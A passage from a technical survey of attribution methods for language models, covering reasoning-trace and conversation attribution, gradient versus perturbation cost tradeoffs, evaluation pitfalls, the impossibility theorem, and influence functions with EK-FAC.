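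To trace credit back through the reasoning, FlashTrace first scores everything before the answer. It then makes the reasoning the new target, weighting each token by the credit it just received, and scores the text again. In the monitor example, the first round gives 0.2 to the sentence about monitors and 0.8 to the second step. The next round divides that 0.8, giving 0.32 to the sentence about monitors and 0.48 to the first step. The other two facts receive credit only in a third round, because their only path to the answer runs through both steps.

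Pan and colleagues normally stop after the second round, which they found was usually enough. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions requiring several facts and a final calculation, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for an exhaustive version that follows every token separately. Its RISE was 0.128, slightly worse than the exhaustive version's 0.116. The loss of accuracy can be larger when many weak paths carry the influence. *Tracing the Evidence* describes a model whose answer about a picture depended on an officer's cap. Direct scores ranked the cap 164th among 176 parts of the image, and following only the strongest path raised it to 51st. Adding up all paths, much as CAGE does, raised it to second.

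The FlashTrace score is never negative. Pan and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much information reached the target, not of causal effect, and they use deletion tests to check whether it predicts causal effects. Because those tests score the whole response, including the reasoning, a good result shows that a method found the parts of the prompt that the whole response depended on, but not that it traced the final answer correctly.

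### DeltaTrace

An ordinary backward pass multiplies tangent slopes, which are gradients at the real prompt. These predict the effect of tiny changes, but masking a sentence is a large change. DeltaTrace, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, uses secant slopes instead. It runs the model on the same response twice, once with the real prompt and once with an end-of-sequence token in place of every source token. If a number inside the model changes from $a_0$ to $a_1$ between the two runs, and an operation $f$ takes it as input, the secant slope is

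$$\frac{f(a_1) - f(a_0)}{a_1 - a_0}.$$

The function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ has a tangent slope of 0 at the actual input of 2, but its secant slope from the reference input of 0 is 0.5. Multiplying the secant slope by the change in input, 2, gives the full change in output, 1.

Attention multiplies weights by values, and both can change between the runs. Suppose a weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and a value from 1 to 3, so their product rises from 0.5 to 2.4. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the other quantity's average over the two runs. This attributes $0.65 \times 2 = 1.3$ to the change in the value and $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ to the change in the weight, which add up to the full increase of 1.9.

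Applying such rules backward through the model yields a slope $m_i$ for each source token's embedding. If $\Delta e_i$ is the difference between the token's embedding and that of the end-of-sequence token, the token's score is

$$A_i = m_i \cdot \Delta e_i, \qquad \sum_i A_i = F(\text{real prompt}) - F(\text{masked prompt}),$$

where $F$ is the log-probability of the target span. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured change with only two forward passes and one backward pass. Integrated Gradients needs many passes to get close to the same total. But a token's score is not necessarily the effect of masking that token alone. DeltaTrace divides the effect of masking all the sources together, and splitting the change in a product equally is a convention.

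The model's own tokens receive no credit, because they are the same in both runs. DeltaTrace usually takes the whole response as its target span, so the sentence about forty staff would get credit for making "40" likely in the first step, even if the answer didn't depend on that step.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released, using Qwen3-8B. The examples cover 13 tasks, including finding items in long texts, following chains of variable assignments, answering questions that combine several facts, and solving math problems. DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. For both measures, lower is better. These are some of the results:

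| Task | RISE, DeltaTrace | RISE, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.118 | 0.163 |
| Look up 4 keys | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.201 | 0.194 |
| Look up 8 keys | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.605 | 0.427 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.116 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.248 |
| HotpotQA | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.128 |
| MATH | 0.232 | 0.349 | 0.332 | 0.446 |
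| MoreHopQA | 0.070 | 0.128 | 0.155 | 0.205 |

FlashTrace had the lowest RISE on all three tasks in which the model looked up several keys, and its lead grew with the number of keys. But on the same tasks, DeltaTrace's top 10% included more of the sentences containing the requested items. So a method can find more of the text a person would call relevant and still be worse at predicting which deletions lower the score.

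DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds on 16 examples and FlashTrace took 12.16, a negligible difference. Peak memory was 18.76 gigabytes for DeltaTrace and 21.49 for FlashTrace. On Qwen3.5-9B, which uses a kind of running memory in place of some attention layers, DeltaTrace had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks and a lower MAS on 12.

The share of relevant tokens a method finds also depends heavily on which tokens it can select from. On one variable-tracking task, Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace found 70% of the relevant tokens and Information Flow Routes found 14%. Liang and colleagues, who selected only from the body of the passage, report 72% for FlashTrace and 81% for Information Flow Routes, the older method.

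### AttriCoT

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, a method that needs log-probabilities for a supplied text but not gradients or attention weights. It divides the prompt into $S$ units and the output into $T$ units, usually sentences or reasoning steps, then removes one unit at a time and runs the remaining text through the model. Each pass gives new log-probabilities for all the later output units, so $S + T$ passes, plus one for the original text, are enough to measure the effect of every unit on every later output unit. With 10 prompt sentences and 90 output units, 101 passes yield 4,905 scores.

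AttriCoT then fits a linear equation for each output unit, modeling the average log-probability of the unit's tokens as a constant plus a weight for each earlier unit that is present. If AttriCoT removes only one unit at a time and the fit has no penalty, these weights equal the leave-one-out effects. The fit becomes useful when AttriCoT also runs passes with two units removed, but doubling the number of passes this way improved the results only slightly.

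Wei and colleagues tested the scores on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion weights and five sets of problems. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units, in order of score, and measured how far the log-probability of each output unit fell. The closest competitor to AttriCoT was Thought Anchors, which measures changes in the model's whole predicted distribution. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the area under the curve of these drops was 3% to 19% larger for AttriCoT than for the better version of Thought Anchors, and 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as for the best rankings by prompted language models. On logic puzzles, AttriCoT and Thought Anchors were almost tied. The test somewhat favors AttriCoT, because it measures the same kind of drop in log-probability that AttriCoT uses to compute its scores.

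The scores also show that the first steps of a trace depended heavily on the prompt and the next ones less. The dependence then rose again, peaking about 50% to 80% of the way through the trace, with later peaks for harder problems. Wei and colleagues suspect that it rose because the models were checking their answers against the question, but have not yet tested this.

AttriCoT shares leave-one-out's weakness on redundant text, which matters here because reasoning traces often repeat an intermediate result. Its scores also measure only direct effects, so the sentence about forty staff could still get a score near zero for the final "60" unless we multiplied the effects along paths.

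### Conversations with tool calls

Credit absorption also occurs across a conversation. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) give the example of an airline's assistant that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Attention-based scores gave the most credit to the preceding message, in which the booking system confirmed the cancellation without mentioning insurance. The claim came from an earlier message in which the assistant worked out that the customer was eligible. That message relied on the customer's mention of a health problem and on a booking record, which the assistant found using the customer's ID.

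Tokengeist recovers such chains by applying an ordinary attribution method repeatedly:

1. Score all earlier messages for their contribution to the claim and select up to three.
2. If a selected message came from the user or the developer, stop there.
3. If the assistant wrote it, score the messages before it in the same way.
4. If it is the result of a tool call, go to the assistant message that made the call and continue from there.

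The fourth step follows a fixed rule because the language model has no attention weights for how a database or other tool produced its result. In the airline example, the rule leads from the booking record to the customer's ID. An investigator needs to distinguish the ID, which explains how the record entered the conversation, from the record, which is the evidence about insurance.

Tang and colleagues built a test set of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, with a graph of the earlier messages behind each claim. In the customer-service conversations for airlines and shops, which are one part of the set, ordinary attention-based scoring found 18% of the original sources on average, and using Tokengeist raised this to 87%. A method can find a high share of sources partly because it selects many messages. When Tokengeist used simple text similarity for scoring, it still found 77% of the sources,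 but its links agreed poorly with the reference graphs, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 15%. With averaged attention, the F1 score was 53% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for Qwen2.5-7B.

AttnTrace, which had done better than averaged attention at finding planted passages, did much worse here, scoring about 20% for both models. Success at finding planted instructions doesn't carry over to tracing sources that pass through several messages.

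Language models also produced the reference graphs, and people checked samples, so the scores measure agreement with these annotations, not the effect of removing messages. GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's side of the customer-service conversations, but open models traced them, so the results show where an open model finds the relevant information, which may not be where GPT-4.1 found it. When Tang and colleagues had two open models both write and trace the messages, Tokengeist still did much better than a single round of scoring, though only on the conversations that the models could reproduce closely enough.

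### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model fills in a row of blanks over many steps, so it has no next token to explain and no fixed set of earlier tokens to hold constant. We can ask how the prompt or the steps affected the output, and Nguyen points out that we can also ask which earlier states explain a half-finished text. To find out which steps settled the answer, we can disturb one step, run the rest of the process and measure the change in the final text's log-probability. The final text's score doesn't divide naturally into a sum over steps the way an ordinary language model's score divides into a sum over tokens.

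Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, adapt Integrated Gradients to follow the prompt's influence over time. At step $t$, their method, DLIG, holds the partly filled text $X_t$ fixed and runs the model with the prompt $C$ and with the prompt masked. It then integrates gradients between the two sets of internal representations at a chosen layer. If $F_t$ is the log-probability of the tokens generated so far, the scores $s_i$ satisfy

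$$\sum_i s_i = F_t(X_t, C) - F_t(X_t, \text{masked}).$$

Completeness thus holds separately at each step and layer. But the sum includes the positions of the generated text, because masking the prompt changes their internal representations too. At deeper layers, these positions can receive some of the credit due to the prompt, as reasoning tokens do.

Aswal and Hudelot used DiffuGPT-M, a small model that fills in its text over 64 steps. On one task, deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, the model answered "Yes" too often. DLIG centered the credit just above layer 7 of 24 for both "Yes" and "No" answers. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the two answers drew on the prompt at different depths of the network. A simpler measurement showed that the model was confident from the first step when it answered "Yes", but only barely confident when it answered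 "No".

In a second task, the model had to follow a chain of facts to choose between two options. When it chose correctly, the credit was concentrated on the facts in the right chain more than expected by chance. This concentration was strongest in the later layers and weakened as the text neared its end. Aswal and Hudelot recommend using DLIG, which takes little compute, as a first check on an explanation before running experiments that alter the model's internal computation. All their results come from one model, so the patterns may not hold for larger ones.

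### Whether another reasoning trace would have led to the same answer

CAGE, FlashTrace, DeltaTrace, AttriCoT and Tokengeist explain a text that already exists. When AttriCoT removes a reasoning step, it scores the original later steps instead of letting the model write new ones. DLIG likewise holds the tokens generated so far fixed at each step. None of these methods shows whether a different reasoning trace would have led to the same answer.

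In the monitor example, the step "40 − 10 = 30" had a total influence of 0.48 on the answer in the original trace, but the model could have reached the same answer without it by calculating $40 \times 2 = 80$ and $10 \times 2 = 20$, then subtracting to get 60. To find out how often it would, we have to delete the step, let the model continue from there many times, and compare the final answers. For a sentence in the prompt, we have to generate whole new traces with and without it. Wei and colleagues note that such resampling takes far more computation than scoring one existing trace.

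Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a reasoning trace the final answer depended on in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They took traces in which reasoning had clearly raised the model's confidence in its answer, cut them off after each sentence, and made the model answer immediately. The answer often settled well before the end of the trace, after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. They also changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition math problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the point where it had settled, and in 61% when they kept only the text up to that point and changed numbers there.

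These experiments shorten or damage a trace rather than let the model reason differently. Scalena and colleagues compared separately generated traces for the same math questions. For gpt-oss-20b, the sets of answers that the model briefly favored during each trace had a median overlap of 0.71 between pairs of traces, where 1 means identical sets. Separate attempts therefore tend to consider similar answers, but this does not show that they depend on the same parts of the prompt.

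## Choosing between gradient and perturbation methods

Gradient methods are generally faster than perturbation methods when the sources are thousands of single tokens. With only a few dozen passages, however, removing each one in turn can take less computation than Integrated Gradients.

### Passes, memory and access

The compute needed for an explanation depends on the number of sources $n$, random ablations or orderings $m$, integration steps $k$, and target tokens $T$.

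| Method | Passes to explain the whole answer | Passes to explain each target token separately | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, input times gradient, relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, $T$ backward | Weights, memory for a backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | $k$ forward, $k$ backward | $k$ forward, $kT$ backward | Weights, memory for a backward pass |
| Each source alone | $n$ forward | $n$ forward | Log-probabilities for a supplied text |
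| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ forward | $n+1$ forward | Log-probabilities for a supplied text |
| ContextCite | $m$ forward | $m$ forward | Log-probabilities for a supplied text |
| Shapley values | $m(n-1)+2$ forward | $m(n-1)+2$ forward | Log-probabilities for a supplied text |
| Leave-one-out from text alone | $n$ new answers | – | Text output |

The third column differs from the second only for gradient methods, because ablating a source once measures its effect on every answer token, while each backward pass starts from a single number.

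Suppose a prompt holds 40 passages of 100 tokens each, the answer has 200 tokens, and the question is short enough to ignore. A full forward pass then processes 4,200 tokens. Liu and colleagues estimate two arithmetic operations per weight per token, which comes to about 67 trillion operations for a model with 8 billion weights. Shortened prompts take proportionally fewer operations. A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass if the software computes gradients only for the embeddings, and about twice as much if it computes them for the weights too.

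| Method | Passes for the whole answer | Same work in full forward passes | Passes for all 200 tokens separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2–3 | 1 forward, 200 backward |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100–150 | 50 forward, 10,000 backward |
| Each source alone | 40 forward | 3 | 40 forward |
| Leave-one-out | 41 forward | 40, or 21 with caching | 41 forward |
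| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 32 forward | 17 | 32 forward |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 782 forward | 410 | 782 forward |

If the sources were the 4,000 single tokens, leave-one-out would need 4,001 passes, while the two gradient methods would need no more passes than before. With 40 sources, someone who can see only the model's text has to generate 40 new answers, or 8,000 tokens. Taking ten samples for each shortened prompt and ten for the full one raises the total to 82,000 tokens.

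Gradient methods also need more memory. In a forward pass, the software can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. Storing only some layers' activations and recomputing the others reduces memory use. According to the documentation of LXT, an open-source implementation of AttnLRP, its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers, so four times as many layers need about twice the memory. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) left Integrated Gradients out of its tests on language models with 7 billion or more weights because the method needed too much memory.

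### Measured times

In January 2026, Huang and Chan published the average time each method took to explain how a model had labeled an IMDb film review as positive or negative. They used one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

| Method | Seconds, Llama-3.1-8B | Seconds, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Input times gradient | 0.63 | 0.80 |
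| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

ReAGent and Value Zeroing are perturbation methods. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives that a smaller model suggests, and Value Zeroing sets the representation of one token at a time to zero. Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 rounds of replacement to keep the computation manageable. They also used only 16 steps for Integrated Gradients, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed for accurate totals.

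The gap between 0.63 and 45.2 seconds comes mostly from scoring single tokens. Reading the attention weights requires a forward pass and took 0.31 seconds, so removing ten sentences of a review one at a time should take three or four seconds, less than Integrated Gradients took. The target was also a single word. For longer targets, the times would differ depending on whether the analyst wants one set of scores or a set for each token.

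### Finding the example a model relied on

A fast method is of little use if it picks the wrong source. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) built prompts in which they knew which worked example the model should need. In one task, most examples look like "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh", which fit two rules: add two letters, or double the number of letters. One example, "vvv → vvvvv", fits only the first rule. The model must then complete "i →" correctly with "iii".

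They wrote five tasks of this kind and a sixth that only required looking up a value. They then fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion weights until the models could solve the tasks. A method succeeded if it gave the decisive example the highest score, or one of the two highest. Blocking the model's attention to one example at a time, a form of leave-one-out, worked best overall. Among gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually did best and Integrated Gradients did worst on all six tasks.

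Gradient methods tended to get worse as models grew. Asking the model which example it had used worked better in larger models, especially on two of the tasks. But in Gemma-2-2B, when the prompt had 50 or 100 examples instead of 10, gradient methods worked as well or better, while the model's own reports got worse.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design favors leave-one-out, since nobody can infer the rule without the decisive example. Leave-one-out still failed often, because the models had default rules. In one task, Gemma-2-2B without that example answered 98% of questions correctly when its default rule was right, and 0.5% when the other rule was. Leave-one-out ranked the decisive example first in only 56% of cases in that task, compared with 92% in the adding-or-doubling task, where the default was weaker. Some of these failures are arguably correct attributions, because the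 example contributed little if the model would have given the same answer without it.

The poor result for Integrated Gradients may also be partly due to how it was tested. Ye and colleagues used a foil, the answer under the wrong rule, for leave-one-out, the gradient norm and input times gradient, but not for Integrated Gradients. Their own explanation, which may account for part of the result, is that a prompt partway between zero embeddings and real ones no longer presents the same task.

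### Scores that depend on how much text remains

Comparisons between methods can go wrong because of the test itself. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Pramanik and colleagues used for HETA, are an example. For Soft-NS, each token stays with a probability equal to its score, and the software sets the embeddings of the others to zero. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the model's original predicted distribution and the new one, and $\Delta_0$ is the distance when all embeddings are zero, then

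$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}.$$

A value near 1 means that the remaining tokens almost reproduce the original prediction. Soft-NC removes each token with probability equal to its score and reports $\Delta / \Delta_0$, which should be large.

Huang and Chan point out that the expected share of tokens kept in Soft-NS equals the method's average score. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares of those scores (0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04). Both methods rank the tokens identically, but the test keeps an average of two tokens for the first and 1.2 for the second. The method with the higher scores will usually look better simply because the model sees more of the text.

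Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a fixed number $\pi$. With $\pi = 0.5$, the scores in the example are raised to the powers 1 and 0.5 and become identical, as they should. The corrected tests, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

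The rankings change a lot. These are original Soft-NS results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews:

| Method | Words kept on average | Original Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second because they kept the most words. After the correction, they came last on these reviews, while attention weights and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom to the top two places.

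The corrected tests still give some odd results. On single sentences from film reviews, random scores ranked first on π-Soft-NC for one of the two main models and second for the other. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on π-Soft-NC, but they chose its number of layers by trying several settings on the same tests.

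### Ablated text is unlike training text

Because deleting words also damages the text, a drop in the answer's probability may overstate their importance.

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much a test of an attribution method depends on the way text is removed. They kept the 20% of tokens that a method scored highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They did the same with 50 random selections of equal size and counted how many the method beat. When Llama-3.2 3B judged whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens chosen by attention weights beat 86% of random selections with deletion but only 43% with replacement. When the same model was tested on long film reviews, they did better with replacement, beating 92% of random selections compared with 71% with deletion.

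Basu and Chakraborty count a rate above 55% as evidence that the scores are faithful. Switching the removal method moved the rate for attention across that threshold in five of 28 combinations of model and task. They advise testing with at least two removal methods and comparing the results with random selections. Replacement isn't a neutral standard either, because the new tokens can carry information of their own.

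Such large gaps were rare, though. On short texts where deletion gave the higher rate, the median gap was 1.7 percentage points. Keeping only a fifth of a text's tokens also changes the input much more than removing one of 40 retrieved passages, which still leaves an ordinary prompt. The objection is therefore serious for word-level scores and the later steps of a deletion curve, but weak for leave-one-out on passages.

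Integrated Gradients also has this problem, because its path runs through mixtures of real and reference embeddings that don't correspond to any text. Plain gradients and AttnLRP avoid it because they use only the real prompt.

### Gradients are local and noisy

Gradients can misjudge large changes such as deletions, and their rankings are sometimes worse than random. Basu and Chakraborty found that in 18 of 56 English deletion tests, the tokens chosen by the attribution method did worse than randomly selected ones more often than not. Most of these cases involved gradients. The gradient often gave its highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", rather than to words like "gorgeous" that carried the sentiment.

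On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, gradients beat 97% of random selections in Llama-3.1 8B but only 30% in GPT-2. Rewording the instructions raised the GPT-2 rate on this task from 15% to 69%. Good results on one model and prompt are therefore a poor reason to trust gradients on another.

A practical approach is to find candidate tokens with gradients and confirm them with ablation. If a gradient method picks ten of 4,000 tokens, testing each takes 11 passes instead of 4,001. These tests can't reveal a token that the gradient method missed. However, if removing all ten tokens together lowers the answer's log-probability much less than removing the whole context does, the rest of the prompt probably still contains something important.

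### Deletion tests favor deletion methods

A good deletion-test result for leave-one-out may seem circular, because both measure the effect of removing sources. Huang and Chan write that Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit on performance in deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability, because it measures those changes directly. As with leave-one-out and the top-$k$ drop, this holds strictly only when one source is removed.

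These tests instead measured how often the model's label changed. Value Zeroing had the best average on deletion for Llama, but attention weights beat it on Mistral. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, input times gradient beat Value Zeroing on both models (0.296 to 0.249 and 0.302 to 0.258; higher is better). A method that works by deletion has an advantage in these tests but does not always win.

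Whether the advantage is unfair depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to know which passage to delete should prefer the method that best predicts the effects of deletion. A claim that one method is more faithful in general also needs other evidence, such as results on random subsets the method did not use, results with a second way of removing text, or results with a planted source that the researchers know changed the answer.

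### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attribution methods can do no better than guessing at certain tasks, such as deciding whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. The theorem covers all methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

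A model with one input shows how this can happen. Let the reference input be 0 and the real input 1, and compare two functions:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

$f$ and $g$ are both 0 at the reference and 1 at the real input, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 for both. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell the two functions apart, but the plain gradient at the real input is 1 for $f$, which is rising there, and −1 for $g$, which is falling.

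For the general result, suppose someone uses the attributions to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the real input. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models that fit one description, and sensitivity is the same for the other. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

and tossing a coin already achieves 1. Besides completeness and linearity, the proof assumes the following:

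- The input can vary over a range around its real value, and the reference input is at least partly outside the range that the question concerns.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models with either behavior inside that range and simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.
- The method has to work for every model in the class, with no further knowledge of how training shaped the model.

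The theorem doesn't rule out that a method might work on most trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks, none of them language models, on five tabular and three image datasets. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing on almost every dataset. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

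For prompts, the first assumption matters most. A passage is either present or absent, and the question is usually how the output changes without it. Removing the passage gives the reference input, so with a single source, a complete method answers that question exactly. With several sources, it can still mislead, as Shapley values do in the *Andor* example. The theorem applies more directly to small edits. A high score for "forty" in "The office has forty staff" does not show whether changing it to "fifty" would make the answer more or less likely.

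Nguyen notes that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on mixture-of-experts models, because the method isn't complete there. This gives no reason to trust its scores on those models more.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate that if a model's output can't change too fast, about 20,000 evaluations can detect with over 90% probability whether it responds to small changes in ten continuous inputs. Prompts are easier to test, since ten passages have only 1,024 subsets. We can find out what "fifty" would do by making the change and scoring the answer again.

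### A decision procedure

1. Establish what access is available. With text output only, the choice is limited to comparing repeated answers with and without each suspected source. With log-probabilities for a supplied text, any of the forward-pass methods will work. Gradients and attention weights require an open model.
2. Choose the largest sources that are still useful, and count them. At about 100 sources, leave-one-out takes as many forward passes as Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes forward and backward passes together, so ablation is the better default below that number.
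3. Choose a method for the purpose:

| Purpose | Up to about 100 sources | More sources, or single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of deleting one source | Leave-one-out | AttnLRP or gradients to find candidates, then leave-one-out |
| Find all planted passages | Each source alone, then TracLLM | AttnTrace, or TracLLM without attention weights |
| Divide credit or payment | Shapley values | Shapley values for whole documents |
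| Explain why the model preferred one word to another | Leave-one-out with a foil | Contrastive gradients, then ablation |
| Explain many answers from one model | AT2 | AT2 |
| Follow a long reasoning trace | AttriCoT | FlashTrace or DeltaTrace |

4. Remove the top few sources together and score the original answer again. Do the same with 20 random selections of equal size. If the method's selection lowers the score more than all 20, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21. For word-level scores, repeat the check with a second way of removing text, and treat the scores as uncertain if the two results differ.

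## Tracing an output to training examples with gradients

Most people can't retrain a language model to check a training example's score, so they usually have to rely on the gradient estimate alone. The estimate's accuracy depends on how the method treats the training process.

### The influence function

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $J$ over $N$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$. For a language model, the loss $L$ on a text is minus its log-probability. To find the effect of one example $z_m$, we count it slightly more or less than the others and see where the minimum moves:

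$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes the example. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m, \theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta).$$

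$H$ is the curvature matrix, which contains the second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by $\epsilon = -1/N$ gives the predicted shift in the weights, and multiplying that by the gradient of the target score $f$ gives the predicted change in the score:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta).$$

This is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017. A negative value means the answer would be less likely without the example. Many papers instead report the effect of adding a copy of the example, which has the opposite sign. The product of $H^{-1}$ and $\nabla f$ is the same for every training example, so we compute it once per answer and then need only one gradient and one dot product per example.

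### Removing one of three numbers

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, the training examples are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on an example $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the fitted value is 3. At that point the gradient of the loss on 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, and the curvature is 1, so the derivative $d\theta/d\epsilon$ is 3. Removing 6 corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/3$, which gives a predicted shift of −1. The true shift is −1.5, because $\theta$ moves from 3 to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

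The gap comes from treating a curve as a straight line. Solving for the minimum exactly gives

$$\theta(\epsilon) - 3 = \frac{3\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon},$$

which is close to $3\epsilon$ only when $\epsilon$ is small. Removing 6 also removes a third of the total curvature that held $\theta$ in place, but the influence function still uses the curvature from all three examples. For the mean of $N$ numbers, the true shift is $N/(N-1)$ times the predicted one. That is 1.5 times for three numbers and 1.000001 times for a million. The gap comes back if we remove many examples together. Without a fifth of the data, the true shift is 1.25 times the prediction.

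A curved target score adds another error. Let the target score be $-\frac{1}{2}(2 - \theta)^2$, which is, apart from a constant, the log-probability of the value 2 under a bell curve centered on $\theta$. Its slope at $\theta = 3$ is −1, so the predicted change on removing 6 is $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$. The score actually rises by only 0.375, from −0.5 to −0.125, because $\theta$ moves past the peak at 2 and down the other side.

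In the example, training had a single best solution and reached it. With a language model, many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* summarizes work from 2022 in which Juhan Bae and others divided the difference between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three of the parts accounted for most of the difference, and all three arise because these assumptions don't hold or because of the usual way of working around them.

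Influence functions approximate well the effect of a smaller change than retraining without the example. Bae's group called this effect the proximal Bregman response function. We start from the trained weights and adjust them to raise or lower the loss on one example, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions or moving the weights far. The behavior of the adjusted model can differ a lot from that of a model trained without the example.

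### Approximating the curvature matrix

The curvature matrix has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it has $10^{18}$ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take about two million terabytes, and inverting the matrix takes far more work than storing it.

Leaving the matrix out would mean comparing gradients directly, which gives poor results because training data constrain some combinations of weights much more than others. Removing an example shifts the weights along each direction in proportion to the gradient's component divided by the curvature. A component of 1 therefore shifts the weights 100 times as far along a direction with curvature 0.1 as along one with curvature 10.

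Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for large models with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). They first replaced $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, a close relative that has no negative curvature, and added a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal so that an inverse always exists. EK-FAC then simplifies $G$ as follows:

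1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each has its own smaller matrix.
2. Within a layer, the gradient at each token is a product of two lists: the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. Assume that these vary independently. The layer's matrix is then a Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, where $A$ describes how the inputs vary together and $S$ does the same for the output gradients.
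3. Invert the two small matrices separately, since $(A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$.
4. Keep the directions that $A$ and $S$ define, but measure the curvature along each of them again from real gradients. This correction is the "E" in the name.

For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, the full matrix would have about 4 quadrillion entries. $A$ and $S$ together have 272 million, and the correction adds 64 million.

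The older approach, an iterative algorithm called LiSSA, may need thousands of steps for each answer, and each step takes at least as long as computing a gradient. Grosse and colleagues compared LiSSA with EK-FAC on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response function about as well as LiSSA did, and took far less time when explaining several answers. Both did better than comparing gradients directly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) introduces more accurate approximations of the inverse.

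### Early results on large language models

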